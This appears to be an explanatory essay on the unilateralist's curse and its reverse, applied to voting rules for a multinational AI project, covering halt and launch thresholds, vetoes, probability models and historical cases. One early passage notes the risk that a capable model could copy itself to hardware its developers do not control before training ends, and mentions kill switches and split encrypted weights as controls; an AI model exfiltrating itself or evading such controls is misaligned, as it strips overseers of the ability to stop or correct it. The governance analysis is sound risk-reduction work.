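# The unilateralist's curse and rules that let any member halt an AI project but not launch it

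## A shared AI project and the power to start or stop it

When any one of several actors can take an action alone, the group tends to take that action too often, even if every actor wants what is best for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It happens because the most optimistic actor can go ahead despite everyone else's doubts. Some people conclude that if states build an advanced artificial intelligence together, any member should have the right to stop the work, but none should deploy the system or turn it against a rival unless most or all of the others agree. How well that conclusion follows depends on what counts as stopping, what counts as starting and how many members have to agree.

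### Nine states and their decisions

A joint AI project is a laboratory that several governments fund, own and oversee together. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches one in some detail. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI able to do nearly every economically useful task a human can, at lower cost. The project would have nine founding members with special rights in it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pool money, chips and staff, and ban the largest training runs everywhere else. In return they would get a laboratory that could pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought hopes this would give them a long lead over rivals, and so the chance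 to slow down or pause at a dangerous moment. It warns that the specifics are almost certainly off.

A simpler coalition of nine states is enough to compare rules. Each state has one vote, and they share a single laboratory. The largest state, the host, has half of the data centres, and the other eight have the rest.

The coalition first has to decide whether to begin a training run, the long computation that produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Once the run starts, the members have to decide whether to continue it. That decision matters because some of the danger arises before anyone outside the laboratory uses the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or its developers could misuse it. A sufficiently capable model could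 copy itself to hardware its developers don't control, even before training ends. A rule that covers only public release would come too late to prevent any of these.

If the run succeeds, the members can deploy the model by letting people or agencies use it through a service that the laboratory controls and can later cut off. They can also release the weights, but no vote can reverse that, because anyone who has copied the weights can still run the model. The coalition could also use the model against a rival, for instance to sabotage the rival's own AI project, and what happened next would depend partly on the rival's response. Forethought's list of major decisions, which need more than a simple majority, includes deployment and the release of weights. The list also includes enforcement of the project's agreements, but it does not name an attack on a rival.

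### Launches, halts and votes

A launch is any step that needs a new decision to go ahead, such as a new training run, deployment, the release of weights or use against a rival. A halt temporarily or permanently stops work already under way, for example by ending a training run in its third week or switching off a model that the public already uses.

The members need a voting rule for starting the project and for stopping it. The threshold is the number of members who must agree before the coalition acts. In a coalition of nine states, a majority is five, two-thirds is six, and unanimity is nine. At a threshold of one, any state can act alone (solo action). The threshold also determines how many members it takes to block action. If the coalition needs *k* votes out of nine, 10 − *k* refusals are enough to block, because they leave only *k* − 1 states in favour. Abstaining has the same effect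 as refusing, because the threshold is based on all members, not just those who vote.

Here is how a split of eight to one comes out under each rule.

| Rule | Votes needed | Refusals that block | Eight for, one against | One for, eight against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo action | 1 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Majority | 5 | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 4 | Passes | Fails |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 | Fails | Fails |

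Solo action and unanimity both let a single state override the other eight. Under solo action it can go ahead when they object, and under unanimity it can block something they all want.

A veto is the power of one member to prevent a decision that the others want, so a unanimity rule gives every member a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto power in AI governance, draws some conditions for a working veto from nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. The veto has to act at a specific decision point, as non-proliferation rules do when they restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. It also has to be binding, so a right to send the laboratory a letter of concern is not enough.

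Even a binding veto only preserves the default, which is what happens if the members decide nothing, and the default differs from one question to the next. A finished model stays in the laboratory unless the members vote to deploy it, so a state with a veto can keep it there. But a training run continues unless the members vote to stop it, so a veto does not help a state that wants it stopped, and another state might veto the motion to stop. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the same difficulty. Each member of its Executive Council can veto the decisions of a technical body that maintains limits on AI development, so one state could apparently block a stricter limit as easily as a looser one.

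The founders can also make stopping the default. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a project run by the US government alone, recommends formal checkpoints at which the developers must make an affirmative case for safety before the next stage begins. In a shared project, work would stop at each checkpoint unless the members approved the next stage. Continuing would then need the same approval as launching, so under unanimity any member could end the run with an ordinary veto.

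Without checkpoints, a state that wants to stop a run needs something more than a veto of the usual sort, namely the right to take the decision to halt alone. People who favour a one-way veto want every member to have that right. A one-way veto lets each member stop or block an action and gives it no matching right to start the action alone. For a joint AI project the proposal comes to this:

Any one member may halt the project. The project may launch only when the members broadly agree.

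In the table, a motion to halt falls under solo action, and a motion to launch falls under two-thirds or unanimity. "Broad agreement" to launch could therefore mean six votes or nine, but the right to halt narrows the difference. If the threshold is six and eight states vote to deploy, the launch passes, but the ninth state can halt it the next morning. Unless something limits how long a halt lasts or how often a member may call one, the right to halt turns a two-thirds rule for deployment into unanimity. The two-thirds threshold makes a difference only where a halt would come too late, as with the release of weights or a strike on a rival.

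### Honest error and domination

Two quite different worries lead people to this proposal, and they need different remedies.

The worry about error is that a member may mean well but misjudge the danger. Suppose all nine states want a safe model. Each runs its own tests, and because the tests are imperfect, their estimates of the danger differ. If any state may deploy the model, the one with the lowest estimate will do so, even though the other eight have evidence against it. It helps to pool the estimates, whether by sharing test results, requiring more states to agree before deployment, or simply having a state ask why eight well-informed partners disagree with it.

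The domination worry is that a strong member may judge the model well and want it for itself. Forethought's plan mostly addresses this worry. It is meant to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, AI that goes beyond AGI, because of the risk of a world dictatorship. Yet the plan also gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone, because Forethought thinks no weaker position would be politically feasible. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) openly says that the other states would get real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States would run the project from day to day. So part of the protection has to be physical. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

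A one-way veto would protect against both error and domination, but under different conditions. The vote alone is enough to protect against error, because a host that has made an honest mistake will switch the machines off when the rules require it. A host that means to take over will ignore the vote, so protection against domination depends on who can reach the switch. Sharing evidence helps a great deal against error by correcting mistaken estimates, but it does nothing to stop a state that is seeking domination.

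Powerful parties can also use the power to stop to their own advantage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposal to put a small processor on each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and make it follow agreed rules. They advise against letting rival blocs build these processors for each other, because one bloc might hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips.

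The unilateralist's curse gives a reason to expect too many launches from states that share a goal, but not to expect a grab for power. Defending a one-way veto as a guard against domination therefore requires a separate argument about who holds the data centres and what the other states could do if the host refused to comply with a veto.

### Who can stop a project today

Private companies do most of the work on the most capable AI models, so the power to stop begins with them. A company's management can end a training run or withdraw a product on its own authority, as OpenAI's did with part of its training in the summer of 2026, and its board can replace the management. Many companies have also written safety frameworks. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, these name "tripwire" capabilities that require the company to respond if a model shows one of them. The company might tell the government,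 add safeguards or, in some cases, halt deployment or development. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse found that the companies had not always defined these thresholds well. A company can also rewrite its own framework.

Governments can intervene through law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out this power, which takes effect on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any safety commitments the provider offers there. These powers mainly concern models already on the market, and the article does not expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run. The Commission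 may request "mitigation measures" after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, but it is unclear how much that phrase covers.

Hastings-Woodhouse points to the US Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. A government that used the Act to take up the available computing power could in effect end frontier training outside its own project. Whether it could do so in practice, particularly without Congress or the courts, is disputed.

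So a company's management, or in some cases a government, can already stop a lot of AI work on its own. The proposal differs from current practice in how projects start. No company now needs a competitor's consent to train or release a model, so each can launch alone within the limits of the law, and this is the situation in which the curse arises.

### Joint projects up to December 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) mentions working groups on innovation policy, adoption, supply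 chains and security, but no shared model.

Seven states moved closer to a shared AI laboratory on 2 December, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The members are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with support from the European Commission. According to the French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners including the chipmaker AMD have committed 800 million euros over five years. The states plan to add 100 million hours of graphics-processor time each year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, work on frontier models should start in the second quarter of 2027.

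According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states are preparing a consortium to pool their computing capacity. The consortium will be the shareholder of a separate non-profit company, the laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. The founders have not yet settled the terms on which the laboratory will publish models or their weights. The article does not mention a right for any single state to halt the work.

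The consortium will take a legal form that the European Union created in 2022 for digital projects shared by at least three member states. Each contributing state gets voting rights, which the consortium's statutes define. The European Commission sits in the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions on actions funded by centrally managed EU programmes. That veto would not stop a training run that the states financed themselves. The law does not require a one-way veto or a threshold for launches, but it seems to let the seven states write either into their statutes. A halt clause would have to bind the laboratory as well as the consortium, because the laboratory will decide what to train.

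## Why an action that any one actor can take is taken too often

A company that can release an AI system without asking its competitors is in much the same position as a country that can cool the planet without asking its neighbours. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces the problem with an invented example in which any of twenty states could lower the Earth's temperature by spraying sulphate particles into the air. All twenty mean well, like the nine states that tested the same model and got different results. Nineteen decide against spraying, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the planet cools by almost one degree.

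### How the chance of a mistake grows

Suppose each of N actors could take an action, such as releasing the weights of an AI system. The action has a true value, V*, which counts everything good and bad that would follow for everyone and is the same whoever acts. V* is positive if the action would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. None of the actors knows V*, so each makes an estimate, which equals V* plus an error *d*. The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. Any actor whose estimate is above zero takes the action.

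Suppose V* is negative, so that everyone ought to hold back. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if the error is large enough to push the estimate past zero, which means that *d* must be greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor then correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). Independent probabilities multiply, so all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is what remains:

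P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To calculate probabilities, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a variance of 1. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within one unit of the truth. If V* is −1, F(1) is 0.841, so a lone actor wrongly acts 15.9 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrong action for larger groups, and for actions half or twice as harmful.

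| Actors able to act alone | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 9 | 96.4% | 78.9% | 18.7% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

When an action's true value, V*, is −1, Bostrom and colleagues say that the chance of at least one actor taking it passes 50 per cent with four actors, though it is actually just under 50 per cent with four and passes it with five. On the same assumptions, if any member of a nine-state coalition could deploy a model alone, a deployment this harmful would go ahead about four times in five.

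As the number of actors, N, grows, the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts approaches certainty. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves this. The chance that any one actor refrains is F(−V*), so the chance that all of them refrain is F(−V*) to the power N, which shrinks towards zero if F(−V*) is below 1. The only exception is where errors have an upper limit and the action is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

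In this model, a very harmful action can do less damage on average than a milder one, because an actor has to make a bigger mistake to favour it. With nine actors, the average loss (the harm multiplied by the chance that someone takes the action) peaks at about 0.8, when the action's true value, V*, is roughly −1. For an action twice as harmful, the average loss is about 0.4.

If the action is good, with V* at +1, a group of five misses out only if all five actors underestimate its value enough to hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Letting any one actor go ahead is therefore an excellent rule for a group that cares only about never missing an opportunity. When any one actor can block the action instead, a single underestimate can stop it, so good actions are taken too rarely.

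### The highest estimate and the average one

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Several bidders want an item that is worth the same to all of them, but none knows exactly how much. Each estimates its value, and the winner is usually the one who overestimated the most. If bidders offer what they think the item is worth, the winner will tend to pay too much. Actors in the unilateralist's curse want the common good rather than a bargain, but in both cases the result depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group.

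This is also why the curse does not contradict Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, if each member of a group is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Larger groups do hold better information, but when any member can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average. With nine actors and the errors assumed above, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 0.33, but the highest is on average 1.49 too high, compared with 1.16 for the highest of five.

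Nobody in the model is selfish, so the figures in the table exclude the extra bad launches that people seeking private gain would cause. Nor do the actors lean towards optimism, since their estimates are too low as often as too high. The bias appears only in the group, because a low estimate can't prevent a launch when somebody else has a high one. If actors do lean towards optimism, even a lone actor will act too often. Pessimism can offset the curse, though Bostrom and colleagues suspected in 2013 that this was rare.

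The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful for AI. Developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they will share some mistakes. If half the variance in each actor's error comes from a source common to all five, the chance of a wrong action at V* = −1 drops from 57.8 to about 41 per cent. If their errors were identical, the five actors would behave like one, and the chance would be 15.9 per cent again. The curse weakens as errors converge, but the group also becomes less able to catch mistakes, because a vote won't correct an error that everyone shares.

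The curse is most severe for actions that no one can undo. It is milder when someone can reverse the action, but people still waste effort undoing what others have done, damage may occur before anyone notices it, and two actors who disagree can end up repeatedly doing and undoing the same action.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting for the common good and could each take or block an action regardless of the others. Under the principle, they should become less willing to do so alone, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts, or blocks, too often. The principle doesn't specify how to do this, but the paper describes several ways.

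One remedy is for the actors to talk. If five actors pool their estimates and act on the average, the chance of wrongly taking an action with V* = −1 falls to 1.3 per cent. But talking can be slow, and actors may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share. A scientist who has accidentally made an airborne strain of HIV, for example, can't easily consult the world about whether to publish the recipe. And people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and each one's conclusion is common knowledge between them, but governments rarely start from the same beliefs.

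Actors who can't talk to each other can still require a higher estimated value before they act. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because winning would be evidence of having guessed too high. Someone facing the unilateralist's curse can reason in a similar way. Their decision matters only if nobody else acts, which would mean the others have all seen something that put them off. So they should estimate the action's value assuming they are the most optimistic person in the group.

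How high the bar should be depends on the assumptions. In the paper's example, V* comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the errors have the same distribution as before. An actor alone should act on any estimate above zero. Two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should require 1. At V* = −1, a bar of 1 cuts the chance that one of the four wrongly acts from 49.9 to 8.8 per cent. But at V* = +1, the same bar stops the action from happening about 6 per cent of the time, when before it almost always happened. To set the bar correctly, each actor has to know how many others there are, how noisy the estimates are and that everyone else is following the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this.

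A forum essay called *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines what fully rational actors would do if each had only an impression that an action is good or bad. It draws on work on juries by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer to show that following your own impression can't be a stable strategy. If everyone else followed theirs and nobody acted, you would conclude that they all had bad impressions, and you wouldn't act either. But if everyone reasons like that, you can't infer anything about the others' impressions from their inaction, and you may as well go back to trusting your own. The stable strategy is to act on a good impression only some of the time, at random, with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and not acting.

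In the essay's example, fifteen actors have impressions that are right 75 per cent of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad for them. The essay's condition implies that each actor with a good impression should go ahead about 14.5 per cent of the time. The group then takes a harmful action 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their impression, and misses a good action 18 per cent of the time. Adding more actors barely changes these figures. Rational actors still do far worse than a majority vote of the same fifteen, which would make either mistake less than 2 per cent of the time.

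Voting is one form of what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor may still believe the others are wrong but leaves the decision to the group or one of its members. In their deliberately silly example, the tallest person decides. That would remove the curse, since a tall person is no more likely than anyone else to be the most optimistic, but it would leave everyone exposed to one person's mistakes.

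For five actors, the table below compares these methods under the paper's assumptions.

| Method | Wrongly acts when V* = −1 | Wrongly holds back when V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Each uses the best raised bar (about 1.13) | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| One chosen member decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Pooled average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Bostrom and colleagues plot the average payoff of each method across a range of values. Majority voting comes close to the payoff of someone who knows V* exactly. Letting one member decide does nearly as well as the raised bar, with much less calculation. Voting in effect uses the middle estimate, so one wildly optimistic member can't sway it much, and people already accept it as a way to make decisions. It requires members who can communicate and will respect the result.

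Sometimes an existing institution can do the same job. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. National law helps less with dangers that cross borders. If each country decides for itself whether to allow something, the most optimistic country will allow it, and the curse reappears among governments. States with advanced AI therefore have a reason to adopt a shared rule even if each already regulates its own companies well.

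Then the group has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues mostly count those who are able to take the action, because they are easy to identify. That might skew the result, since some people may lack the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea and never prepared for it. It also leaves out everyone else the action would affect, so the votes of a coalition of nine states would settle a question that matters to billions of people elsewhere. They also consider a state that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. The others would have reason to exclude it, because only they would be giving up some of their freedom to act.

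### What people do in experiments

People may correct for the curse without having heard of it. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. In some studies, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios in which they could cause a risky event on their own. In others, members of the public played games for money.

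In Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment, a group chooses between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a reward. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes, along with the probability, from 51 to 100 per cent, that the hint is right. All the players want to open the right box, so they differ only in what they know.

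Someone playing alone should follow any hint that favours B. In a group of three where everyone uses the same rule, each player should insist on B only if the hint is at least 74 per cent reliable. In a group of ten, the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

Lewis and colleagues found that people were usually less cautious than they should have been. Participants often forced an event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Some also held back from events that looked worthwhile because they didn't want to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. This reluctance was usually the weaker tendency, but it reduced the excess of forced events when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

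The curse may be weaker among a few governments deciding whether to deploy a dangerous model than among, say, the thousands of people who could post hazardous research online, because there are fewer governments and they would know that the stakes were high. It's hard to know how far to rely on this, since an official in a government that fears falling behind might feel at least as responsible for the consequences of holding back as for those of going ahead.

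### The Progressive and Joseph Rotblat

By most accounts, only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all four had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of the Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979. They argued that secrecy was feeding the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small security elite. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build hydrogen bombs, but thought publishing it was worth the risk.

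The case shows that the restraint of four governments counts for little once a fifth party can publish. It doesn't show that the fifth party was wrong to publish, and Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to tell. The case also fits the model only loosely, because the four governments had their own strategic reasons to keep the secret. Their silence is therefore not good evidence that they thought publication would be bad for the world.

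In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that when uranium atoms split, they release more neutrons than it takes to split them. This meant that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. Rotblat assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell no one, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He told some colleagues, and Bostrom et al. credit him with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. By then he believed that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

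Rotblat's story is closer to the model, since he was trying to act for the common good and came to think his estimate had been too favourable. But one person's change of mind doesn't establish what the action was really worth. If others had made the same discovery, one of them might soon have spoken up anyway. And he spoke up because he feared a rival, a fear that can push people to act even when their estimates of the danger are sound.

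The harm is beyond doubt in one of the paper's examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, which had practically none in the wild. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. But Austin seems mainly to have wanted something to hunt and a reminder of home, so self-interest may explain his decision just as well as an honest mistake would.

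We can't tell from these examples how often the curse occurs, because somebody acted in all of them. When everyone who knows a dangerous secret keeps it, the case usually goes unreported.

### Dissenters who were right

Some of history's most admired people acted alone against the judgement of those around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among his colleagues and followed the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle. In 2013 they had also discussed Galileo, who on a strict reading of the principle should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the sun. They called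 this embarrassing for their argument.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. Its examples of people who acted alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. The essay argues that much already discourages people from acting alone. They want to fit in and stay loyal to their friends, they may face prison, lawsuits or the loss of a career, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. The essay says people who want to stop something should instead argue from the specific harm it would do.

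One of the essay's examples, Stanislav Petrov, acted alone to stop a dangerous process from going further, rather than to start one. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Admiring him is consistent with wanting many people to be able to halt something and few to be able to start it.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than those who failed. They also say it matters whose opinion counts, since Ellsberg's colleagues might have voted against the leak while much of the public might have voted for it. A commenter on the forum essay adds that the model assumes a shared idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church lacked. This point defends the model against the counterexamples, but it also limits where the model applies, because governments in a coalition may lack a shared idea of the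 common good too.

In their main reply, Bostrom and colleagues (2013) accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm so far. If past societies were far too deferential, the curse would have pushed them in the right direction, and lifting it would have made things worse. Whether to lift the curse today therefore depends on whether people are still too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues think deference has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for being original and for being first.

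In 2013 they also suggested that humanity might have been lucky. All the individual risks people took on new knowledge could have amounted to a single bet on science that happened to turn out well. Anyone who believes this has no reason to expect the next technology to turn out well too.

For advanced AI, the answer seems to depend on how much resistance a developer meets. The essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, on the grounds that people widely understand the possible harms and well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part. AI doesn't fit that description well. Its developers disagree about the harms, many of them believe they are acting for the good of humanity, and investors reward them for going ahead. They face little of the social pressure that Semmelweis faced.

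The principle could also help the wrong people. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of mafia bosses, each of whom could break up their cartel by walking out. The rest of society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Governments that learn to act together on AI will also have more power over everyone outside their coalition, which may or may not be good.

### Where institutions already deal with it

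Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepted the argument but doubted that the curse matters as often as one might think. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he points out that societies have had a long time to adapt to people who act on bad judgement. No single city is likely to start cooling the planet, though many could afford to, because states settle such matters in long, tedious negotiations. Those negotiations were designed to solve coordination problems, but they also make governments compare their estimates.

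Other institutions let the optimists go ahead, then catch their mistakes later. Suppose a researcher's computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule that might have side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though the curse seems to call for caution when many competitors are running similar searches, because the later stages of testing exist to find side effects. Markets work similarly. Most people who start an unusual business are wrong about its prospects, but society gains from the few who turn out to be right.

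Armstrong makes three exceptions. The first is for very unlikely disasters, which happen too rarely for institutions to learn from them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The scientists defended it with ordinary laboratory safety methods, which nobody had designed for a pandemic. The second is for areas with weak regulation, such as the petrol industry of the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to deal with the lead companies added to fuel. The third is for new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A large technology company can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and if the product becomes popular, a government may find it very hard to withdraw.

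Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fell under all three exceptions. Governments have since begun to regulate AI, and the European Commission's power to request the recall of a model is the kind of later check his argument relies on. How much such checks protect depends on the decision. An overoptimistic choice to start a training run is a little like passing on the malaria molecule, as long as someone tests the model before it can do harm and can stop the work if it fails. After a developer releases the weights, no later check can catch the mistake.

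## Why a veto for every member produces the opposite error

People most want a veto over the release of weights, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. If each of nine states can forbid the release, it happens only if all nine think it worthwhile. The most pessimistic state then decides for everyone, just as the most optimistic state does when any of them can release the weights alone.

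### The same model with the sign reversed

The 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse describes a similar problem that arises when any member of a group can "spoil" an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues call these cases equivalent to the original "with merely the sign reversed". Their first example is a Norse myth in which Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, wept for him. Everything did except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Similarly, one actor can spoil a rehearsal that needs the whole cast by missing it, and one country can block a treaty that needs every signatory by failing to ratify it. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block most resolutions, although some of those vetoes plainly serve national interests.

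The paper uses one name for both problems. Calling the second one the reverse curse makes them easier to tell apart. In the reverse curse, a group blocks good actions too often when any one actor can block them.

Suppose a project has a true value, V*, of +1, so that everyone ought to want it. On the same assumptions as before, a member blocks the project if its estimate falls below zero, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. Each member therefore lets the project through with probability F(1), or 84.1 per cent, and all N members do so with probability F(1)^N. For any positive value, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is

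P = 1 − F(V*)^N

The chance of a wrongful veto is 57.8 per cent with five members and 78.9 per cent with nine. These are also the chances that at least one of five or nine actors would wrongly take an action worth −1 if each could act alone. The figures match because the bell curve is symmetric, so an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Vetoes will go wrong more often than solo launches if officials tend to overstate dangers, and less often if they tend to understate them.

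Nine members with vetoes would block a project worth +0.5 about 96 per cent of the time, but one worth +3 only about 1 per cent of the time. The projects a coalition loses will therefore mostly be modest ones, which may reassure someone who favours vetoes, but what counts as modest depends on how noisy the members' estimates are. If their errors were three times as large, a project worth +3 would be blocked as often as a project worth +1 is here.

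A right to halt work at any time also gives each member more than one chance to be wrong. Suppose a training run worth +1 has to pass three checkpoints, and nine members judge it afresh at each one. It would pass all three less than 1 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a member that was satisfied at one checkpoint will probably still be satisfied at the next. Still, adding checkpoints, like adding members with a veto, makes it more likely that a worthwhile project is blocked.

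Members with vetoes can correct for the reverse curse the same way people who can act alone correct for the original one. A veto changes the result only if all the other members approve. A member considering a veto should therefore estimate the project's value assuming its own view is the most pessimistic in the group.

In the earlier calculation, four people who could each act alone should require an estimate of at least 1. Blocking a project worth V* is worth −V* compared with letting it go ahead, so by symmetry each of four members with a veto should block only if its own estimate falls below −1. The threshold is −0.54 for two members and about −1.45 for nine.

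A member of the group of four whose estimate is −0.6 should let the project go ahead despite thinking it harmful. If all four follow this rule, the chance that they block a project worth +1 falls from 49.9 to 8.8 per cent. But a project worth −1 then gets through about 6 per cent of the time, when before it almost never did. The rule would also be hard for a government to follow, because it would have to explain to its voters why it didn't veto a project it believed would do harm.

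### Other versions of the idea

Economists had modelled both errors together about thirty years earlier. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) describes an organisation in which two people judge projects, some good and some bad. Both want the organisation to do well, but each sometimes misjudges a project, and they can tell each other only whether they approve. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, either person can accept a project, and any project one rejects goes to the other. In a hierarchy, both must approve.

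If one person approves a project with probability *p*, a polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and a hierarchy with probability *p*². Suppose each person approves 84.1 per cent of good projects and 15.9 per cent of bad ones, to match the figures above. The polyarchy then accepts 97.5 per cent of the good projects and 29.2 per cent of the bad ones. The hierarchy accepts only 2.5 per cent of the bad projects, but it rejects 29.2 per cent of the good ones.

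Sah and Stiglitz showed how to choose between letting either of two people approve a project and requiring both to approve it. The rules give different results only when the two people disagree. If the projects they disagree about are worth having on average, either person should be able to approve one. If not, both should have to. When both people are as good at recognising good projects as bad ones, the choice depends on how common bad projects are and how much they lose compared with what good ones gain.

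They also showed that an organisation can combine the rules. Suppose nine states split into three panels of three, and a project goes ahead if any one panel approves it unanimously. Each state then has a veto, but only within its own panel. On the same figures, the coalition would accept 93 per cent of good projects and about 1 per cent of bad ones, far better than a single judge could do. But a state can't stop a project that another panel has approved, which is a drawback for anyone worried about catastrophe.

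Davis (2020) applied the 2016 paper's remarks on spoiling to internet censorship, in a forum post called *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. Davis had seen people cite the curse as a reason to suppress writing, and suspected that some of them wanted to protect an interest group's power. Suppose several people read each forum post before publication, and any one of them can stop it. A reader who censors a post that the other readers think is fine is acting alone, just like an author who publishes against everyone else's advice.

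A commenter pointed out that the term in the title usually has a narrower meaning, the power to silence a speaker by being loudly offended. Davis suggested letting readers vote on posts after publication, so that harmful ones would drop out of view. One commenter replied that this comes too late for a post that reveals someone's home address. Another thought the people who read posts in advance should take a vote, which avoids both errors. An AI coalition could use either remedy, but a vote held after model weights are released would also come too late to help.

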